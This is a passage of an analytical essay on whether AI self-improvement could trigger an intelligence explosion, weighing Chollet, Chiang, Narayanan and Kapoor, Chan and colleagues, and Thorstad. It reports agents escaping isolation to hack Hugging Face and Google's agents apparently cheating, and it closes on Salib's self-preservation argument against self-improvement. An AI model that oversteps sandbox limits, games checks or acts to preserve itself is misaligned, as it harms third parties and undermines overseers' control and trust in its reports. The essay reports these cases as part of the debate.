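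Yudkowsky interpreted the evidence about isolated children differently too. Sight also develops badly in animals that grow up in the dark, although much of the machinery for vision is inherited. Natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without light or other people, because both were almost always there. The children's difficulties show that human brains rely on culture, but they don't show how much of the resulting ability culture supplied, or that an engineer could not supply that part another way.

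Chollet also claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their experiments still had to use ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster rather than 1,000, because the researchers would have to wait for results and choose smaller experiments. He also guessed that if only their processors were a thousand times faster, progress would be at most 5 times faster. These are one person's guesses, and the second looks low for a field that has since depended so heavily on computing power. But Chollet's claim is right only if faster brains would barely speed up progress, which is hard to believe.

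The premise holds for people, but it is much less convincing as a limit on AI, whose surroundings include whatever computers, data and problems its developers give it.

### Intelligence stored in civilisation

Chollet argued that most of what people can do depends on things outside their heads. Someone who makes notes or writes a computer program moves part of their thinking into the world. Books, computers, language and institutions hold far more of it, and through the institution of science people can solve problems that no individual could. On this account, an AI that improved its own "brain" would improve a small part of a large system.

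This is Chollet's strongest premise as a description, and nobody in the exchange denied it. The participants disagreed about what follows from it. Alexander gave the invention of writing as an example of an intelligence explosion that has already happened. People became clever enough to write things down, and their descendants could then learn from the record and build on it. Stored knowledge is part of how intelligence has increased itself, and it is easy to copy into a machine. Companies train language models on a large part of what people have written, so an AI does not start without human culture, as a child raised in the jungle would.

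Yudkowsky used the board game Go to argue that a machine might not even need the record of human knowledge. Go masters learn from teachers and from centuries of recorded games, and no beginner could reinvent this knowledge alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it defeated one of the world's best players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself and within three days was far better than any human. Yudkowsky added that human civilisation must also have taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

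Go is an unusually convenient case, however. A computer can play a complete game in moments, and the rules determine exactly who has won, whereas a biologist may wait months for a result and then argue about what it means. When the interviewer raised AlphaGo, Chollet conceded that exponential growth of ability was probably possible "to some extent" within a single specialised area. That concession matters because the area could be AI research. Some of that research resembles Go, in that a program can try thousands of variations of a piece of code and measure whether they run faster. Other parts, such as testing whether an idea still works in a very large model, require long and expensive experiments.

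Recent AI-assisted proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, show more clearly how a machine and a culture can combine. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The AI systems depended on the mathematics that earlier generations had built up, but they went well beyond it.

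### Whether a mind can design a better mind

Chollet's fourth premise is that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Billions of people, over thousands of years, built the mathematics, machines and institutions that may one day produce superhuman AI. He concluded that such an AI could not design one more intelligent than itself, just as no individual human can.

This follows only if no single machine can go much further on a problem than civilisation has gone by working hard at it. Yudkowsky pointed out that chess is a counterexample, since people had studied the game for centuries when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who thinks AI design is different has to explain why. Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups of people think very efficiently. In 1999 Kasparov beat thousands of people in a game where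 they coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters.

One game of chess is weak evidence about science, where people can divide the work instead of voting on each move. A simpler problem with Chollet's conclusion is the word "single", because an AI company can run many copies of a system at once, give them different tasks and let them share the results. Yudkowsky saw no practical difference between a hundred agents and one if they pursue the same goal. If designing a better mind takes a civilisation's worth of work, a large enough group of AI agents might supply much of it, starting from everything people have already published.

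Ted Chiang came to a similar conclusion in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises the essay as a critical examination of the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang's main example was a compiler that compiles itself, which Yudkowsky had used in 2008 as an example of a program whose self-improvement stops.

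Suppose a programmer writes the source code of a new compiler with better methods for making programs fast, and translates it with the old compiler. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler produced it. So the programmer uses the new compiler to translate its own source code, which produces a second copy that does the same job faster. If that copy translates the source code again, the output is identical to the copy. To make more progress, someone has to think of a better method and write it into the source code.

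The analogy is exact for compilers, since a compiler must preserve what its source code does. It can make a method run faster but can't replace it with a better one. An AI system that writes software can. Claude's gains on Anthropic's speed test came from finding new ways to do the same calculation, which is the step Chiang's programmer had to do. The analogy was more persuasive in 2021, when no program was much good at that step. It is still a useful test of any claimed self-improvement, because a system that only carries out old ideas faster will soon stop improving. Even a system with new ideas may run out of them on a narrow task, since there is a limit to how fast any computer can do a given calculation.

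Chiang believed that recursive self-improvement occurs in civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries, who disputes the conclusion of Chiang's essay, mostly agrees with this point in *Until Its Time Comes*. Chiang's view describes history well so far. But people can copy and edit a program, which they could never do with a brain, so history is a weaker guide to what a program can do for itself.

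### Steady science from growing effort

Chollet's last premise concerns how self-improving systems have behaved in practice. He saw such systems everywhere. For example, better robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to win the resources for larger armies, and investors reinvest their profits. None of these grows without limit, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His closest comparison for a self-improving AI was science, which produces technology, including better instruments and computers that help scientists make further discoveries.

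Chollet argued that science advances at a steady rate even though it consumes exponentially growing resources. The growing numbers of papers and patents, he said, measure how many people do research rather than how much they learn. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the importance of major discoveries from the past century or more. If science were accelerating, later decades should contain more discoveries or more important ones, but the ratings were roughly flat over time in every field. Chollet attributed this to the first people in a new field making the easy discoveries, so that their successors have to work harder for smaller ones. Researchers also need longer training as knowledge grows, and each can master only a narrower part of it.

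Barak disputed Chollet's account of recent science. He thought that progress had been accelerating because scientists use its results. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, on which physicists then run simulations. Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's account but blamed bureaucracy and the need for every human to learn everything from the beginning, whereas an AI can copy what another has learned. He replied to the claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially by saying that the world economy has done so for a long time. When one resource ran short, people increased the supply or found a way to do without it.

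The economy is a good counterexample to the claim that growth must be linear, but it gives little support to anybody who expects an explosion. It has recently grown by a few percent a year, with millions of clever people looking for ways around its bottlenecks, and that rate is consistent with gradual progress. Yudkowsky replied that some feedback loops, such as the one in a nuclear weapon, run far faster than others. He was right that slow loops don't prove that all loops are slow, but this doesn't show how fast an AI loop would be.

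More fundamentally, Chollet's comparison with science leaves out where the growing effort comes from. Suppose that each advance in a field takes twice as much work as the one before. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, the field makes one advance every 15 years. Its output is steady while its input grows exponentially, as Chollet described. But scientists' discoveries have increased the number of scientists only indirectly, by making societies rich enough to train more of them.

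In automated AI research, an advance could enlarge the workforce directly. If researchers make a model more efficient, they can run more copies of it on the same chips, and the copies can all do research. Each advance may still take twice as much work as the one before, but if it also triples the amount of research the copies can do, advances come faster. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 8 and the one after that a little over 5. If the intervals kept shrinking at this rate, an unlimited number of advances would fit into three years, so something else would have to stop the process. If each advance raises the amount of research by only half, the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 16 and then to 21, and progress slows even though the AI is improving itself.

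The two cases differ in the returns to research effort, r, which is above 1 in the first and below 1 in the second. The history of science is evidence about how quickly discoveries become harder to make, but it can't determine r by itself, because r also depends on how much each advance adds to the research workforce. Steady output from growing input is compatible with both cases.

Chollet is therefore right that ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks move, but it does not follow that progress must stay linear. The feedback he left out may also have begun, since the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI is already speeding up AI progress dramatically at the leading companies.

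### Chollet's more recent position

Chollet has since become considerably more optimistic about how soon capable AI will arrive. In 2017 he wrote of superhuman AIs that people would develop collectively "over centuries". Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview from March 2026, reports that he now expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030. The forecasts don't strictly conflict, because general intelligence need not be superhuman.

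He has also founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue an alternative to today's neural networks. The news site The Decoder explains that its planned system would write small programs to solve problems and keep the useful parts in a growing library, so that it improved with experience. According to Summify, Chollet wants this improvement to happen without human involvement and puts the approach's chance of success at about 10 to 15 percent.

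None of this means Chollet has withdrawn his 2017 argument. He always accepted that self-improvement was real, and a system that improves without human help can still run into bottlenecks. But he also reportedly thinks that the core of a general intelligence might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. The store fits his old view that most intelligence lies outside the brain, but the short program fits it less well, because a capable AI could read, test and rewrite a program of that length.

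## The argument that superintelligence would grow out of society

The view that Chollet, Chiang and Heylighen share implies that superintelligence, if it comes, will be a growing system of people, machines and institutions. Many people who accept this also assume that the system would grow slowly, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

### The global brain

Heylighen compares the global brain, his network of people and computers, to a nervous system for society. People and programs act as neurons, and connections such as the links between web pages act as synapses. As in a brain, no member understands the whole network.

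In the 1990s Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen worked out how such a network might learn. They proposed a web whose links would grow stronger each time a reader followed them, much as synapses grow stronger between neurons that are active together. If readers often went from page A to page B and then to page C, the web would add a direct link from A to C. They tried this on a network of 150 common English nouns. Volunteers repeatedly chose the word that seemed most related to the one on the screen, and links that had begun at random came to join words with related meanings. Nobody designed the resulting network, but all the judgements about which words were related came from people.

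Heylighen also emphasised cooperation through traces that people leave in a shared place. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term from the study of termites, which add mud where other termites have already left some. Wikipedia grows in a similar way. One reader writes a clumsy paragraph, another corrects it and a third adds a date, and they may never talk to each other.

These mechanisms are real, but it is hard to say what observation would show that the network had become superintelligent. It stores and finds knowledge far better than any person can, but it also spreads mistakes and has no obvious way to choose and pursue a goal. The global brain is therefore more useful as a description of where human ability comes from than as a testable forecast.

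### Language, writing and bureaucracy

The most ambitious recent version of the argument is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which three members of a Google research team published in *Science* in March 2026. The paper rejects the picture of "a single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it is godlike. It describes history as a series of intelligence explosions and argues that each came from a new social unit that could do thinking its members could not, rather than from better individual brains.

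They write that primate intelligence rose with the size of the group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then allowed people to build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions, which can coordinate over longer periods than any of their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. They write that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

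On this reading, large language models continue the series, because companies train them on the written record of human social life. Evans and colleagues expect the next unit to mix people and AIs, in which one person may direct many agents or one AI may serve many people. An agent with a hard problem may copy itself, give the copies different parts of the job and combine their results. Evans and colleagues compare the outcome to the growth of a city.

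Parts of this history are open to dispute. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Language also required a brain that could learn it, which chimpanzees lack. At least one of the leaps therefore seems to have involved better brains as well as a new social unit.

The word "explosion" also has an unusual meaning here. It usually means years of progress packed into months, but writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, and most of the world's adults could not read until the twentieth century. This history is weaker evidence for a slow future than it may seem. Writing spread slowly partly because every new reader had to spend years learning to read, while a copy of an AI agent can read from the start.

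In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related criticism of forecasters who imagine that AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only "pure, undiluted progress". The criticism is fair to anyone who leaves institutions out, but it does not show how quickly institutions would change or how much a group of AI agents could do without them.

### Argument inside a single model

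Evans and colleagues rely on an experiment that two of them helped conduct. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers examined whether these chains resemble a conversation and whether the resemblance helps.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain of reasoning and counted four kinds of conversational move: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more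 likely to contain a shift of viewpoint, than those of an ordinary model built on the same base. The gaps were larger for QwQ-32B, at 46 and 38 points.

These comparisons can't show that conversation improves the answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can often match a pattern of activity inside a neural network to a recognisable idea or habit of speech. Kim and colleagues chose a pattern that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and added it at every step while the model wrote. They tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, adding the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 percent to 54.8 percent, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

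They also trained models of 3 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting, to see whether conversation would appear without encouragement. Over 250 steps, the accuracy of one model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and its output began to include self-questioning and comparisons between approaches.

Kim and colleagues first showed some models worked solutions written as dialogues, and showed others solutions to the same problems written as monologues. The models then went through the same training. After 40 steps, the Qwen model that had seen dialogues was right about 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the one that had seen monologues. For Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40 percent and 18 percent. A Qwen model that had seen neither eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so the dialogues mainly helped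 Qwen learn faster.

The intervention is good evidence that something connected with conversation helps a small model solve arithmetic puzzles, but it is less clear what. The altered model also checked its work almost six more times per puzzle. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar habits account for roughly a fifth of the improvement. Randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less than the surprise pattern, beating random patterns unrelated to conversation by only about 4 percentage points. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from one habit, perhaps the readiness to stop and reconsider, rather than from conversation in general.

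The experiment provides much less evidence about civilisation, and it may even count against the social view. This "society" was one model, whose voices had no separate experiences or interests and had all learned from the same data. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model simulates a group or a single mind arguing with itself. If one program can get some of the benefits of debate by itself, a machine needs less from the society around it than Heylighen thought. Even if good reasoning is social in form, as Evans and colleagues believe, it could still take place on one computer in a few minutes.

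### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the fullest argument for a slow pace. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of life. They do not forecast superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Their closest concept is the "co-superintelligence" of people who use AI well, which Narayanan described in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

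Their argument concerns the steps between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a coding agent. Diffusion follows as people and firms adopt the product. Narayanan divides diffusion into two parts. Early adopters first learn to use the product well, and then organisations, laws and training change to suit it. He expects the second part to take decades and thinks it has not really started even in software engineering.

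Electricity is his main example. Factories once had a single steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the engine with an electric power source, which didn't work. The gains came when they sent power to where it was needed and arranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which also required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training people. The change took 40 years. A better generator would not have shortened it much, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of a better AI model.

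Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. Capability is what the system can do when someone lets it try, and power is what it can change in the world, which also depends on money, equipment, legal permission and other people's consent. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog essay on the dispute, describes the link between the two as the main disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that depends on institutions and incentives.

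An AI system that designed a promising cancer drug in an afternoon would still need permission from others to test it on patients, and Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor apply this reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because an AI that improved its own design would still face external obstacles.

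In September 2026 Narayanan extended the argument to AI research, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research AI now does. He expects AI to take over any work that people can clearly specify as a task. People would keep the work that connects the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, and they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control. But he says a closed loop could upset this balance, so he suggests that governments regulate closed loops.

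Part of the forecast is therefore a recommendation. If people stay in every cycle because a company or a government insists on it, progress is slow by choice, and a company that dropped the requirement might go faster. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. Narayanan also told the Seoul audience that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that RSI might cause, but he then argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

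*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is correct, and AI differs from them in at least one relevant way. It can help a firm rewrite its software, train its staff and reorganise its work, whereas electricity could not help a factory owner decide where to put the machines.

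AI could also become cheap very quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed job kept falling fourfold every year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost any organisation could then afford to try what only the richest can do now. But neither cheap AI nor good advice would shorten a ten-year clinical trial by much, so the case that change would take decades is stronger in medicine than in office work.

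### Whether a society of AIs would be slow

Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", in the debates inside reasoning models, in the way professionals now work with AI, and in groups of agents that copy themselves and cooperate. This is true only in their broad sense of the term, which also covers a Sumerian grain office. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence, requiring it to outperform large organisations of people.

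But Evans and colleagues are right that a social process need not be slow. Human societies change slowly partly because people take about twenty years to grow up and train, exchange a few words a second, and sleep. AI agents have none of these delays, and a society of them could run inside one company's data centres.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a society could be. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million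 to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies now employ.

The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that all computing power would go to research and none to customers. Agents may also use far more tokens than the calculation allows. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined Google's announcement in May 2026 that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The agents used 2.6 billion tokens. If 500,000 tokens equal a day of one person's work, that is 5,200 working days, or about twenty years, yet undergraduates commonly build simple operating systems as a project.

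This comparison is rough, because Google's total may include text that the agents read as well as text they wrote. But even if Chan and colleagues' central figure is fifty times too high, one company could still run the equivalent of 400,000 researchers. Wasted tokens alone are therefore not enough reason to assume that a society must be slow.

Agents can also organise themselves without waiting for people to build institutions. In an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They gained some power over the outside world without any firm having to adopt anything first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an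 attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption. Their argument that AI will take decades to transform society therefore applies much better to its useful effects than to its harmful ones.

### Shared blind spots and outside feedback

A stronger reply from sceptics is that a million copies of one model would have less varied ideas than a million different researchers. Narayanan describes what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse, because people who use the same or similar models come to have similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

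Adding reviewers helps less when they are similar, because they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw in an experiment. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three miss the flaw in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the three are copies that miss it for the same reason, they all miss it in 20 percent of cases, and adding a thousand more copies would not lower that rate.

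Real agents would fall in between. Kim and colleagues found that a single model can produce voices with different approaches, and a developer can mix in models from other companies. This variety helps with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but much less with a false belief that every model learned from the same books and websites.

Another limit on a large research workforce is that extra researchers help only as far as they can split the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one. A thousand agents could test a thousand ways of cleaning training data at once, but an experiment that depends on which way works best couldn't start until those tests were finished.

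A group of agents also needs a way to discover its mistakes. Google's agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run of the operating-system project, and the human team added safeguards and ran it again. Evans and colleagues want to build such checks into permanent institutions. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury have clear rules, whoever fills them. They propose similar roles for people and AI agents. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. They argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, which is a reason to want outside institutions even if a company could progress faster without them.

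How much outside feedback a society of agents would need depends on the subject. Agents can test code inside a data centre, but they need cells and patients to test a cure. Such a society could therefore become very good at AI research while medicine changed at roughly the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, similarly write that even AI superior to people in general might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations all take time.

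## The argument that AI could set off an intelligence explosion

The current case for an intelligence explosion concerns a society of AI agents working as researchers inside an AI company. Chan and colleagues set it out in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, who set up the sceptical AAAI panel in 2008.

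Chan and colleagues claim less than Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They write that automating AI research might trigger one, and that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so the support from the people listed is not entirely independent.

### How the loop works

In the feedback loop, AI systems do research, which gives a company a larger effective workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

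Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of a model that can do everything its researchers do. If the copies find a way to halve the computing power each one needs, two million can work on the next improvement. Or they might find a better training method and use it to produce a more capable model, in which case there are still a million copies but each gets more done.

Counting copies of a model is easier than estimating how many researchers a gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they admit is questionable. This could overstate the gain, because a model that scores twice as well on some test may be no better at choosing experiments. It could also understate the gain, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

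To show that research labour matters, they ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but it doesn't quite prove that having ten times more researchers would speed progress up as much. A company that lost nine-tenths of its staff might have to abandon important experiments, but if it had ten times as many staff, most of them might be left waiting for chips.

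### How it differs from earlier loops

For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, which go into computers that run better design tools. This feedback loop has not caused an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI would do much more of the work.

If a project's steps follow one another and software accounts for 10 percent of the total time, doubling the software's speed shortens the project by 5 percent. If software accounts for half the time, the same improvement saves 25 percent, and if it accounts for all of it, 50 percent. As AI takes over more tasks, each advance therefore speeds up more of the research, even if the advances get no bigger. AI that improves its own software also doesn't have to wait for new chips.

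Chan and colleagues estimate that the workforce would also grow a hundredfold within months or years of full automation if efficiency kept improving at today's pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. A hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times faster, since many would duplicate each other's work. But no field has ever gained researchers this quickly, so the steady progress of human science is a limited guide to what would happen. The lack of precedent also weakens the case for an explosion, because economists have tested the relevant mathematical models only against growth of a few percent a year.

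### Why AI research might come first

Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research early, partly because the work is digital and easy to measure. They also expect this because automating research would give a company a major advantage over its competitors, and because AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. To automate a law firm, an AI company would have to obtain the firm's records and learn what good legal work looks like. For its own research, it already has the code, the experimental results and experts who can judge what the AI produces.

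These reasons apply best to the parts of research that leave a record. A company's files show which experiments it ran, but may not show why a senior researcher thought one idea promising and dropped another. AI could take over most of the work early and still need people to choose which ideas to pursue.

### Four sources of friction

Chan and colleagues discuss four kinds of friction that could slow the loop or stop it.

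The most familiar objection is diminishing returns, which come from duplicated work and from discoveries getting harder to make. The answer is that the AI workforce might grow fast enough to keep r, the returns to research effort, above 1. Past progress in AI suggests it would, although the data are limited and the models simple. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Any explosion would therefore end, but it is uncertain how far it would go first.

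Research also needs computing power and data. If testing an idea requires experiments that grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Better algorithms alone would not solve this, because they would make experiments cheaper but also let researchers train larger models for the same money, and those models would need larger experiments. Researchers might avoid the problem by predicting from small experiments what will work in large models. They can already do this to some extent, but Chan and colleagues leave open whether they can do it well enough.

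The supply of new text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's progress for long, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models now learn partly by making many attempts and finding out which succeed. AI research also allows some learning by trial and error.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues reply that an explosion could still occur if automation spread quickly enough. If people's share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit would rise from ten times to a hundred. They cite an economic model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, who developed the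 model with two others, are also among Chan's co-authors. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

Finally, some processes take time, above all the training of large models. Developers might reduce this delay by improving models they have already trained or by finding training methods that reach the same capability sooner, but it is unclear how far either would go. Ord shows mathematically that if each pass through the loop has a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. Once passes cannot get any shorter, progress can speed up only if each pass produces a larger improvement. If a pass takes three months, a tenfold gain in a year requires each of the four passes to improve the AI by a factor of about 1.8, and a hundredfold gain requires a factor of about 3.2.

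Chan and colleagues support their answer on diminishing returns with historical data. On computing power, stubborn tasks and training time, they mostly show that a way round the obstacle might exist. That is enough to support their stated conclusion that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the evidence, but it doesn't show that an explosion is likely.

### Thorstad's demand for stronger evidence

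Thorstad argues that the claim that AI could set off an intelligence explosion is so strong that it needs much more support than a coherent account of how one could happen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Thorstad's paper for this objection when reviewing criticism of the idea.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Chalmers, for example, imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. At a constant growth rate of 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it takes just under 18 months.

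Thorstad thinks such a claim starts out improbable, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI would face the same shortage of easy ideas if it took over the research. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across.

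Another reason is that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chip of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as the best chip of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady improvement.

The chess result depends partly on the rating scale. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The weather forecasting result can't be explained this way. But the loop that Chan and colleagues describe doesn't require intelligence to grow in step with computing power, because it can also work by reducing the computing power needed to run the same level of intelligence.

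Thorstad's criticism of earlier arguments is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

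In Bostrom's formula, the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. If an AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that the difficulty falls as the AI improves. An AI that is twice as intelligent then applies twice the effort to a problem that is half as hard, and improves four times as fast. He based this assumption on the history of computing, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites an economic study that found that keeping chips improving at the same rate took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

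This is a serious problem for Bostrom's model, but Chan and colleagues' argument works even if progress gets harder, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's examples can't show whether it would, because new drugs did not enlarge the workforce that developed them.

World population is Thorstad's best example of growth that stopped accelerating. A model published in 1960 implied that the population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued. The population is now about 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good warning against assuming that a trend will continue. But population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, so further progress no longer led to faster growth. A company that makes its AI researchers cheaper has no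 similar reason to run fewer of them, though it could run out of chips or useful work.

The long acceleration before that also makes accelerating growth seem less extraordinary. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size for much of the past million years. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A model like this can still describe a short period well, and that period might include a very large rise in capability.

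A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, asked why a few days of acceleration would not be enough to meet the paper's definition. The reply compared a short burst to population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but a limited burst could still matter a great deal. If AI research ran at ten times its usual speed for a year and then returned to normal, it would have made ten years of progress in one.

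Thorstad has complained about people who defend a weaker hypothesis when the original comes under attack. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), he described a version in which AI reaches general intelligence without accelerating growth, and called it "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". Chan and colleagues' position is between that version and the original. They predict accelerating growth if the loop takes hold, but they don't say it would continue until AI was a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad's objections give good reason to doubt that an explosion would go that far, but less reason to doubt that one could begin.

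Even without a software loop, progress could be very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, technology might make a century of progress in a decade, even if computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly than before. This argument avoids Thorstad's objection to accelerating growth, but it depends more on AI's ability to speed up research in fields where experiments are slow.

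### Would an AI build its own successor?

The legal scholar Peter Salib raised a different doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argued that even an AI that could improve itself without much difficulty might have good reason not to, because the improved version could be a threat to it. Salib writes of wants and fears metaphorically, and his argument requires only that the AI act as though it were pursuing a goal.

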